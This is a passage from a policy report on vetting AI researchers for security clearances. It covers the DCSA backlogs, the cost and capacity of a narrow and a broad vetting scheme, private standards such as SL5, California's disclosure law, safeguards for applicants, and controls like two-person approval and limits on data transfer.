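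### The 2018 backlog

The system has failed badly within the last decade. In 2014 OPM, which then ran most investigations, ended its contracts with USIS, its largest investigation contractor, after the Justice Department accused USIS of passing off at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete and hackers broke into the company's network. OPM had nobody ready to replace the company's investigators. The backlog grew from about 190,000 cases in August 2014 to a record 725,000 by April 2018. The Senate Intelligence Committee heard at a 2024 hearing that a Top Secret clearance took about two years at the worst point.

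OPM rebuilt its workforce to more than 7,000 federal and contract investigators by 2018, let them do more interviews by telephone and video, and sent teams to places with many applicants. The government also reduced the workload. Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting* explains that continuous vetting let DCSA move investigators from periodic reinvestigations to new cases. The backlog had fallen to about 200,000 by early 2020.

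It then grew to just over 290,000 by September 2024. That December, DCSA's director approved a list of "quick wins" from an internal team, and by April 2025 DCSA was reporting that its inventory had fallen 24%.

This history is mildly encouraging for the narrow case, since the agency has cleared backlogs many times larger. But it lost control of its caseload after losing a single contractor and took years to recover. It also can't repeat the most effective remedy, which was to stop offering routine reinvestigations.

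### The delayed computer system

DCSA still depends on old computer systems. The Defense Department began developing a replacement, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), in 2016 and expected to finish it in 2019. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and on keeping the old systems running. According to GAO, the department expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

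DCSA paused the project in early 2024 and decided to modernise the old systems instead of building everything from scratch. GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule, under which development would finish by the end of fiscal year 2027. The agency has not identified the "critical path", the chain of tasks in which any delay would delay the whole project, or calculated how likely delays are. Programme officials replied that a fixed critical path would misrepresent their flexible way of working, but their failure to meet earlier deadlines may weaken that argument. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the government postponed at least 46% of the vetting-reform milestones that depend on NBIS.

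Overbaugh told Congress that DCSA had been in "an identity crisis" and that the Pentagon had dismissed its leaders. GAO's findings support much of his criticism, although as acting director he had an obvious motive to blame his predecessors. A new programme for AI researchers would start while DCSA was moving millions of files to new software and had a permanent director who started only in May 2026.

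### AI in background checks

In June 2026, DCSA said that AI was cutting some of its work from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The claim is about gathering and sorting evidence before a decision. An official described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the results to a human analyst, who decides what to do about the evidence.

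The work amounts to about 43,000 requests a year, less than 2% of the agency's 2.6 million investigation activities. Software can probably do this sorting well, but it would not by itself shorten the wait for an adjudicator. Even if every Top Secret investigation took no time, the average contractor case would still last 146 days.

A separate service, eVetting, already automates the adjudication of simpler cases. According to the Performance Accountability Council, 39 agencies use it, out of a target of 68. It could help with the case of a software engineer who has lived in Ohio all her life, but someone like Hannah Pruitt, who has a Chinese-born husband and recently used cannabis, would still need a human adjudicator.

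### What the two cases would cost

The table below applies DCSA's prices for fiscal year 2027, which took effect in October 2026, to the narrow and broad cases. It assumes everyone goes through a Top Secret investigation, because model weights may be worth as much to a foreign government as Top Secret documents.

DCSA charges $990 extra when an investigation requires work abroad. The table adds this fee for 63% of people, the share of AI researchers at US institutions whose first degrees are foreign. It also assumes that 16% fail a polygraph, as in the "suspicious" setting of the 2003 review, and that each failure leads to a second investigation at full price. It further assumes that 2% of people are denied and that half of those ask for a hearing. DOHA's director told the March meeting that 98% of clearance cases end favourably, so 2% is a reasonable guess.

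| Item | Price each | Narrow case | Broad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret investigation | $5,890 | $29.5 million | $412.3 million |
| Work abroad, for 63% | $990 | $3.1 million | $43.7 million |
| Search of public online posts | $280 | $1.4 million | $19.6 million |
| Adjudication | $350 | $1.8 million | $24.5 million |
| Polygraph test | $1,000 (assumed) | $5.0 million | $70.0 million |
| Investigation after a failed polygraph | $5,890 (assumed) | $4.7 million | $66.0 million |
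| First year of continuous vetting | $94.80 | $0.5 million | $6.6 million |
| Hearings | $20,000 (assumed) | $1.0 million | $14.0 million |
| Total | About $9,400 a person | $47 million | $657 million |

Leading AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, so $47 million would be a small expense for them. The government would find $657 million harder to justify for people whose work is mostly public, and most universities could not pay their share.

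The level of investigation affects the total cost more than anything else. Investigation and adjudication cost $735 per person at the Secret level and $6,240 at Top Secret. Using the Secret level for everyone in the broad case would reduce the cost of those two steps from $437 million to about $51 million. However, investigators would interview far fewer people, and interviews are the main way to learn things that databases don't record.

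Money is a poor guide to whether the government could do the work. The next table compares the workload at each step with the volume agencies handle now.

| Step | Present volume | Narrow case | Broad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret investigations | 142,800 a year | 3.5% | 49% |
| Adjudications | 722,800 a year | 0.7% | 10% |
| Continuous vetting | 4.18 million people | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Statements of reasons | 1,024 reviewed in a year | 10% | 137% |
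| Polygraph tests | 8,784 in an older Pentagon count | 57% | About 800% |

Continuous vetting would be easy to expand because most of it is automated. Adjudication would be harder to expand than DCSA's count of 722,800 decisions suggests, because many of those decisions are simple, while AI researchers' files would often raise questions about foreign influence. These files would also join the queue that already causes the longest delay.

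The number of investigators would be a serious constraint in the broad case. If DCSA vetted all 70,000 people in one year, it would need nearly 50% more Top Secret capacity. Spreading the work over three years would reduce the extra load to about 16%, which seems manageable if the agency hires early, but many researchers would then remain unvetted for two years or more.

Polygraph examiners would be even scarcer. The Pentagon count in the table comes from the 2003 review and covers only one department, so today's total capacity is probably larger. A government-wide figure does not seem to be public. At one test per working day, or about 220 a year, the narrow case would require 23 examiners for a year and the broad case 318. New examiners need months of training, and the intelligence agencies would compete for them.

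DOHA, the hearing office, would also struggle. Its lawyers review contractors' statements of reasons before DCSA sends them, and NISPPAC's minutes record 1,024 in one year. The broad case would produce at least 1,400, because everyone denied a clearance would first receive a statement, as would some people who went on to win their cases. The lawyers rejected 90 of the 1,024, or about 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate. At the same rate, about 120 of the 1,400 would contain such a mistake. An overloaded office might miss more of these mistakes, leaving researchers to find them.

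### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a clearance would cost much more than the vetting itself. Suppose a company hires a researcher at $300,000 a year who cannot work on its models until she is cleared. If she has nothing useful to do during the average wait of 243 days, the company pays her about $200,000 for no work. If it finds her other projects that are half as valuable as her intended work, it loses about $100,000, which is more than ten times the cost of vetting her.

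If 1,000 people join the companies in the narrow case each year and each is half as productive while waiting, the annual loss is about $100 million. If the companies also barred existing staff until they were approved, and had no other work for them, the loss would be about $1 billion in salaries alone. A scheme would almost certainly have to let current employees keep working while investigators checked them, so the people with the most access would also be the ones who had it longest without being checked.

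Salary is only a rough measure of what a company loses while a researcher waits for clearance. The company presumably expects her work to be worth more than her pay, and a competitor that doesn't require clearance could hire her immediately. But new employees need time to settle in anyway, so a short wait might cost very little.

DCSA sells a faster, priority Top Secret investigation for $6,361, which is $471 more than the standard one. In this example, each day of waiting costs the company about $820 if the researcher is idle, so saving a single day would cover the extra fee. But priority treatment moves one applicant ahead of others, so if every AI company bought it, the advantage would disappear and other applicants for government work might wait longer.

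Preliminary decisions on whether people can start work before their investigation is finished would help more. In mid-2026, agencies took an average of 24 days to make these decisions for high-risk jobs. At that speed, the idle researcher would cost the company about $20,000. But a quick decision depends on a questionnaire that raises no concerns, and many AI researchers would report foreign relatives. The process would be fastest for people with little to report, who would get access based on the least informative checks.

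The Air Force has some evidence that shortening the process saves money. In a pilot, it cut the time needed to bring contractors' staff into its most sensitive programmes by 60–80%. A Pentagon official told the March meeting that this recovered about $100 million a year in work that companies could bill for. The official was promoting the pilot, but the figure is plausible given what cleared engineers cost.

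Government employers face the same delays. In September 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was trying to rebuild its workforce while about 250 prospective hires awaited clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA might help protect AI companies, so adding thousands of researchers to the same queue could delay some of the people meant to defend those companies.

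### Universities and facility clearances

University researchers would be harder to vet than company staff because they move on sooner. If a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract could not start her main project until she had a Top Secret clearance, an average wait would use up a third of the contract. A student on a one-year master's course could graduate a few months after approval.

New students would also keep the cost high after the first round of vetting. If 30,000 people in the broad case are students who stay in the field for three years on average, 10,000 newcomers would need Top Secret investigations and adjudications each year. This would cost about $62 million a year and take up 7% of DCSA's present Top Secret capacity. People who already had approval would add less work. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes about two days to transfer an approval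 within the Department of War.

Universities also lack the administrative structure that the clearance system requires. Before a company can do classified work, it needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the organisation can be trusted with secrets. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company. Its senior managers normally need personal clearances, and it must appoint a facility security officer, who submits applications, trains staff and receives reports on matters such as foreign travel. The company must also explain any foreign ownership, control or influence. More than 13,000 organisations working with the government rely on DCSA's vetting systems.

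Some universities have facility clearances, but they usually keep classified projects in laboratories separate from ordinary teaching. A computer science department is unlikely to have a security officer who knows which files each visiting student can open. A professor may let a new student use the laboratory's servers on her first day without telling anyone outside the group. Sternstein found that the Pentagon already lacks enough people to check the professors it funds, and vetting all their students would add to that work.

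Even companies find the process difficult. The *2025 FAST Study Report* (2026), by MITRE, a non-profit that advises the government, makes more than 170 recommendations and spends 46 pages on how organisations become eligible for classified work before it turns to foreign ownership. Contractors at the March meeting complained that officials take 12 to 18 months to approve secure rooms and buildings. They also asked DCSA to stop forcing universities into a process designed for businesses, and to narrow a question about agreements with foreigners that takes some companies months to answer. A large university might have thousands of such agreements, including student exchanges and joint research projects.

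GAO held focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff who inspect cleared contractors, and in April 2026 it recommended that the Pentagon give these inspectors better tools for analysing risk. DCSA's 2026 plan includes using AI to process facility clearances.

Shared facilities could remove part of the difficulty. The 2025 defence authorisation act created a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on another company's secure systems instead of building their own. A Pentagon official expected such services to resolve up to 70% of the issues that MITRE raised. They would help a university run a few experiments on a sensitive model, but would help much less if the government wanted to control ideas that researchers discuss throughout the workplace.

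A scheme for unclassified work would not legally require a facility clearance, but someone at each university would still have to submit forms, receive reports and end access for people who lost approval. If 200 universities each spent $150,000 a year to employ one person for this, the total would be $30 million a year, more than four times the cost of continuous vetting for everyone in the broad case.

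### Vetting scientists and port workers in bulk

The government already screens many civilians without giving them security clearances. Two of its schemes show that it can check large numbers of people fairly cheaply if it asks only a few factual questions.

The FBI assesses everyone who wants access to "select agents", a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax and Ebola. Congress created the requirement after someone posted letters containing anthrax in 2001, killing five people. Applicants submit fingerprints and a form, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records. It must refuse some applicants, such as those convicted of serious crimes or currently using illegal drugs. The law also bars citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. China is not on that list, so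 Chinese citizens can be approved to work with anthrax in American laboratories, even though they normally cannot get a Secret clearance.

By 2009 the FBI had screened a little over 30,000 people and refused roughly 200, or fewer than 1%. The number screened is less than half the number in the broad case, but the scheme is still a useful precedent for universities, many of which already take part in it. A refused scientist has 180 days to appeal in writing, but there seems to be no published count of successful appeals.

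The low refusal rate does not mean that the checks catch dangerous scientists. The FBI's screening, which began in response to the anthrax letters, approved Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, and he kept working with anthrax for years. The FBI eventually concluded that he had sent the letters. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove his guilt.

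The Transportation Worker Identification Credential operates on a much larger scale. It is an identity card for people who need unescorted access to secure parts of ports and ships. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began enrolling dockers, lorry drivers and sailors in 2007 and had approved about 1.7 million people by late 2010. The TSA checks criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The card lasts five years and costs the worker about $125. At that price, cards for everyone in the broad case would cost less than $9 million.

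TSA sent tens of thousands of applicants an initial notice that they might be ineligible, then reversed itself in the great majority of appeals. Many FBI records listed an arrest but left out a court's later dismissal of the charge. Workers who did have a disqualifying conviction could ask for a waiver, and TSA granted many of these requests. The reversals show that the appeals worked and that the original records were often wrong. Some workers lost months of wages while they collected court papers, and others who were eligible may have given up.

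A port worker can settle most such disputes with one court document, whereas Hannah has no document to prove she would resist pressure on her in-laws. That is the main reason a bulk scheme can handle appeals so cheaply. The card's security value is less certain. In 2011 GAO reported that its undercover investigators had obtained genuine cards by fraud and entered ports with counterfeit ones, in some cases because guards only glanced at them.

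## Narrower forms of vetting and safeguards

The pathogen and port schemes are cheap because everyone answers the same few factual questions. Most employees of a leading AI company don't need to copy its model weights, so the company could also reduce the burden of vetting by reserving its closest scrutiny for the few who do.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed private scheme. Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly defeat the most capable states' top-priority operations, which might involve 1,000 experts and a $1 billion budget. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

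Under the draft, a company gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on the access that position has to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 covers the custodians of model weights. A separate framework document defines the boundaries between levels.

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
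| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and references | Also giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The same | Also special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Staff at every level have to fill in the disclosure form, a "Private SF-86" modelled on the government's questionnaire, and the company checks their answers against sources it can lawfully use. The full form seems excessive for someone in payroll who never works with a model, and a company could easily give SenL-1 staff a much shorter one.

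Companies would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, as well as when someone moves to a higher level or monitoring raises a concern. In the narrow case of 5,000 people, these intervals would mean between 3,300 and 4,600 rescreenings a year, compared with 1,000 under the government's five-year interval for renewing questionnaires. The five-month gap between the top and bottom levels is surprisingly small, given how much more damage a custodian could do.

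If 250 of the 5,000 were custodians, the top level, investigating and adjudicating only them at the government's Top Secret prices would cost about $1.6 million instead of $31 million. If 2% failed, the company would exclude five people instead of 100, and those five could probably do other work there. The judgements would be no more accurate, so nearly all of those excluded would still be harmless, although the harmless share might be lower if foreign services concentrate on recruiting custodians.

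Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited", since a company cannot, for example, search intelligence files. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers to keep out the most capable spies. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, which is a large gap because many researchers in the field come from abroad.

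### Technology control plans

The Just Security article on foreign AI talent starts from export law instead of clearances and recommends technology control plans, which are written procedures for deciding who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used them for decades. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover physical and information security, staff screening, training and the organisation's own checks on whether the plan works.

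An AI company would screen people at three levels. For most staff, it would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether models could help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company would assess them under an adapted version of the government's adjudicative guidelines.

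This plan is narrower than the SL5 draft, because most staff would not have to disclose their debts or medical history. It also relies more on people's contacts and conduct than on their nationality. But a plan cannot ignore nationality altogether, because export licence requirements depend on it. A Chinese citizen with no remaining ties to China would still be unable to work on some weapons-related tests. The article proposes keeping such employees out of those tests but letting them use the models. This would be much better for them than what happened in June 2026, when Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to its newest models for two weeks.

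Suppose Hannah Pruitt leaves her university to test unreleased models at an AI company. As a US citizen, she needs no export licence. If the company's plan covered only foreign employees, the company would never ask about her in-laws in Chengdu, even though Chinese officials could threaten them as easily as a foreign colleague's parents. A company worried about insiders would have to ask citizens the same questions it asks foreign employees in the same roles.

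The article recommends that the plans also include logging what staff ask models and what the models answer. Most industries log who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Such logs record conduct at work and do not require interviewing an employee's neighbours. They would also contain anything personal that employees typed, so a company should restrict who can read them.

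### Reports that applicants can see

Companies that hire outside investigators have to tell the people they investigate. In California, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act sets the disclosure and consent rules. According to the text published by FindLaw, the employer must also name the investigating firm and, if the applicant ticks a box, send them a copy of the report within three business days of getting it.

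The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires notice and written consent, according to FindLaw's *Labor and Employment Update*. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) adds that applicants must get a chance to correct mistakes. The law firm's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains that California's law covers more reports because the federal definition of an investigative report is limited to information from interviews.

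In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) asked Congress to override the California law so that technology companies could check employees for foreign influence without showing them the results, since doing so might tip off a spy. Lyons's organisation helps companies defend against espionage, so he has relevant experience but also an interest in making these checks easier. Just Security suggests a narrower exemption that would cover only the procedural rules, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs.

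Lyons overstates the problem when he tells Congress that the law prevents companies from making these assessments. The law requires disclosure, with limits. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.10* generally lets investigators withhold their sources' names unless the applicant sues. The notice and copying rules do not apply when an employer already suspects the person of misconduct. Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010) shows that the law mostly does not cover companies that investigate people themselves, although Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.53* still requires them to hand over any public records they collect. The exemption would therefore mainly affect people who are not under suspicion, at companies that use outside investigators.

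Even if Congress overrode California's law, the federal act would still generally require employers to give applicants a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it. The act's exemption for national security investigations covers only government agencies, and only after the agency's head makes a written finding, according to the text on GovInfo. Congress would have to override the California law and amend the federal one to give Lyons what he wants.

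Applicants would lose a great deal under a full exemption. If an investigator mistook the civilian university of Hannah's co-author for a military one, Hannah might never learn that the report existed, let alone that it was wrong.

A federal rule on workplace misconduct investigations offers a compromise. Littler's *FACT and How It Affects FCRA and Employment Investigations* explains that an employer need not warn an employee before investigating, but if it takes action against them, it must provide a summary of the report's "nature and substance", which can leave out sources. Under a similar rule for sensitive AI jobs, Hannah would learn that the report linked her to a military university, which is all she would need to correct it. A real spy would also learn something from the summary, but a refusal would already have warned him. Companies should provide the summary before filling the job,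 because a later correction would do Hannah little good.

### Government advice and company decisions

Just Security also suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send companies only a recommendation about each person's access. The White House's June memorandum on AI allows for this kind of help. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), likewise includes wider access to government vetting among its options for voluntary cooperation. It compares four ways of governing AI security by how much security each achieves, how likely companies are to comply and how heavily it burdens industry. It does not rate the burden on employees, who would have the most to lose under this arrangement.

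If an agency advised against Hannah, the company could truthfully tell her that it did not know why. The agency would probably not count as a consumer reporting agency, so she could not demand a report under the California or federal act. Because the agency would have given advice rather than refused her a clearance, she would have no right to the hearing that clearance applicants get. If she sued for due process, the government would argue that the company had made the decision, and a court might never weigh her interest in the job against the risk of error.

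An agency's recommendation on whether to hire someone would in practice be a decision. The company would be free to ignore it, but few managers would, because they would have no defence if they hired someone against the agency's advice and that person stole a model.

Congress could fix this by treating adverse advice as a government decision for purposes of review. The agency would have to send the person an unclassified summary and offer a hearing before an independent reviewer, and the company would have to wait for the result before permanently rejecting them. If the agency advised against 2% of the people vetted in the narrow case and half of them asked for a $20,000 hearing, the hearings would cost $1 million, or $200 for each person vetted. The government would still know more than the applicant, but she would know where to contest the advice.

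### What AI companies do now

Leading AI companies have already hired people from government security and adopted some of its methods. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published in November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. The company uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its superintelligence team in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

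Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs watching its own staff. It told a newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks. It warned in a filing before its stock-market listing that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that foreign states might pressure employees after they joined.

These accounts do not give refusal rates or describe what a rejected applicant can contest. Companies with their own investigators also have less need for an exemption from California's law, since it mostly does not apply to in-house checks. Current best practice does not reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

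### Safeguards for the people vetted

Giving rejected applicants written reasons is the cheapest safeguard. Reasons help most when the company has a fact wrong, as many port workers' appeals showed. They can also help when the facts are right but incomplete. If Hannah knew that her father-in-law was the problem, she could explain that he was a retired teacher. Companies may resist giving reasons because a rejected applicant could use them in a discrimination suit, so a law or a government contract would probably have to require them.

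An independent reviewer can catch mistakes that the original investigators have no incentive to look for. The Pentagon's hearing office rejects about 9% of the statements of reasons prepared for contractors before they are sent, which is good evidence that a second reading is useful. Britain has a Security Vetting Appeals Panel for people who lose a government clearance, but it does not hear job applicants' cases and can only make recommendations. AI companies could share a panel, which would cost less than running one each and make the reviewers less dependent on any single employer. The panel should be able to overturn a refusal, because a company that has already decided someone is risky has little reason to follow a recommendation.

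Lawyers with clearances could help in the few cases that depend on secret intelligence. In some British national security cases, a "special advocate" sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns, but generally cannot discuss the case with that person after seeing it. Suppose the evidence was that Hannah had met a Chinese official in Chengdu on 3 May. She might have proof that she was in Boston that day, but her advocate could not ask her about it. She would therefore also need a summary of the allegation. Most evidence held by companies is not classified, and an ordinary lawyer could see it under a confidentiality agreement.

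Keeping less data would reduce the damage from a theft like the one at OPM. A company could keep the full file until the time for an appeal had passed, then delete everything except the decision, its date and short reasons. In the narrow case, this would remove most of the estimated 75,000 entries about relatives, friends and colleagues. The company could not delete files immediately, because federal rules generally require employers to keep hiring records for a year, and a rejected applicant may need the file as evidence. Deletion would also weaken security, because investigators could no longer compare someone's new answers with the old ones.

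Both refusals and approvals should expire. A rejected defence contractor's employee can usually reapply after a year, whereas an AI company might leave a warning on a researcher's file indefinitely. The reasons for a refusal can weaken over time. Hannah's cannabis use will matter less in three years, and her in-laws may have moved to California. If Congress created a compulsory scheme, it could also set an end date for it, so that officials would have to justify it again. Legislatures often renew security powers with little scrutiny, so an end date would work better if the law also required officials to publish evidence.

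#### Publishing error rates

A company or agency could publish how many people it refused, how many refusals a reviewer overturned, how long cases took, and whether the results differed by citizenship. Outsiders could then compare employers and spot unusual patterns, but they could not tell how many rejected people would have been trustworthy.

Small numbers are another problem. If a share *e* of refusals contain a mistake that a reviewer would detect, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reviews find none is

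(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a company refused five custodians and none of the refusals was overturned on review, that would be little evidence that its decisions were sound. Even if 45% of its refusals were mistaken, it would have a 5% chance of that record. With 100 reviews, an error rate of 3% would give about the same chance of no reversals. Companies should therefore pool their figures, which would also make individuals harder to identify. An independent auditor should check the data, given how much of the government's own vetting data GAO found unreliable.

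### Controls on systems

A company can also rely less on trust by making it harder for any one person to do damage. The SL5 draft requires two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve important operations on model weights. It also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems. Thiergart and colleagues consider two-person approval especially important because private vetting is so limited.

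Two-person approval works best when few people have access. If one person in 1,000 is an insider, a group of 250 custodians has about a 22% chance of containing at least one, but less than a 3% chance of containing at least two. If all 5,000 staff had access, the chance of at least two would be 96%. These figures assume that insiders are independent of one another, but a foreign service might recruit two friends. A lone insider could also trick a busy colleague into approving something harmful. The rule still gives a company considerable protection without requiring it to predict which custodian will betray it.

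Model weights are large files, so limiting transfer speeds can make them slow to steal. The draft would keep weights in isolated enclaves and physically restrict how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at a billion bits per second, but would need 93 days at a million bits per second, giving the company a good chance of noticing. The draft does not set the limit, and a low one could make it difficult to train a model across several sites.

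These controls apply equally to Hannah and her colleagues, whatever their families or debts, and they disqualify nobody. They also protect against people who turn against their employer after being hired, as most known insiders did. To protect model weights, a company with strong system controls could reasonably ask far fewer personal questions.

They do much less to protect ideas. As plain text, the 2,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would pass through the slower connection in under a minute. The draft would also disconnect the company's protected network from the internet, which would have blocked his uploads to a personal cloud account, but an engineer can still remember how a new training method works and describe it to someone else.

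In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND team led by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with 20 experts in AI and security. The experts rated recruitment, careless talk and other human routes as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. The team found little connection between an idea's value and how easy it is to protect. For example, someone could have given away the transformer's central idea in a casual conversation. A thief with enough computing power and skill can also use a stolen idea to improve many later models, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

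The team's main remedy is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that a planted employee can learn only part of it. At the highest of its five security levels, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This would make AI research less productive, because it often depends on combining ideas from different areas, and the experts disagreed about whether the security was worth the loss.

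Protecting ideas from the most capable states also brings back much of the intrusion that system controls were meant to avoid. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reporting of relationships, reviews of social-media use and strict rules on foreign travel in their fourth level. The fifth adds cleared staff, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. They describe clearances as a more direct defence against planted employees than compartments, but "still imperfect". A company could limit these burdens by protecting fewer ideas and lifting the restrictions once competitors have caught up, since some discoveries give an advantage for only a few weeks.

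Lyons proposes letting Chinese researchers under pressure from Beijing report it and receive protection instead of prosecution, which might help with both ideas and weights. A vetting system that treats family pressure as grounds for exclusion encourages someone like Hannah's husband to hide it, and this proposal would give him a reason to come forward. American officials could not protect his parents in Chengdu, however, so he might still keep quiet.
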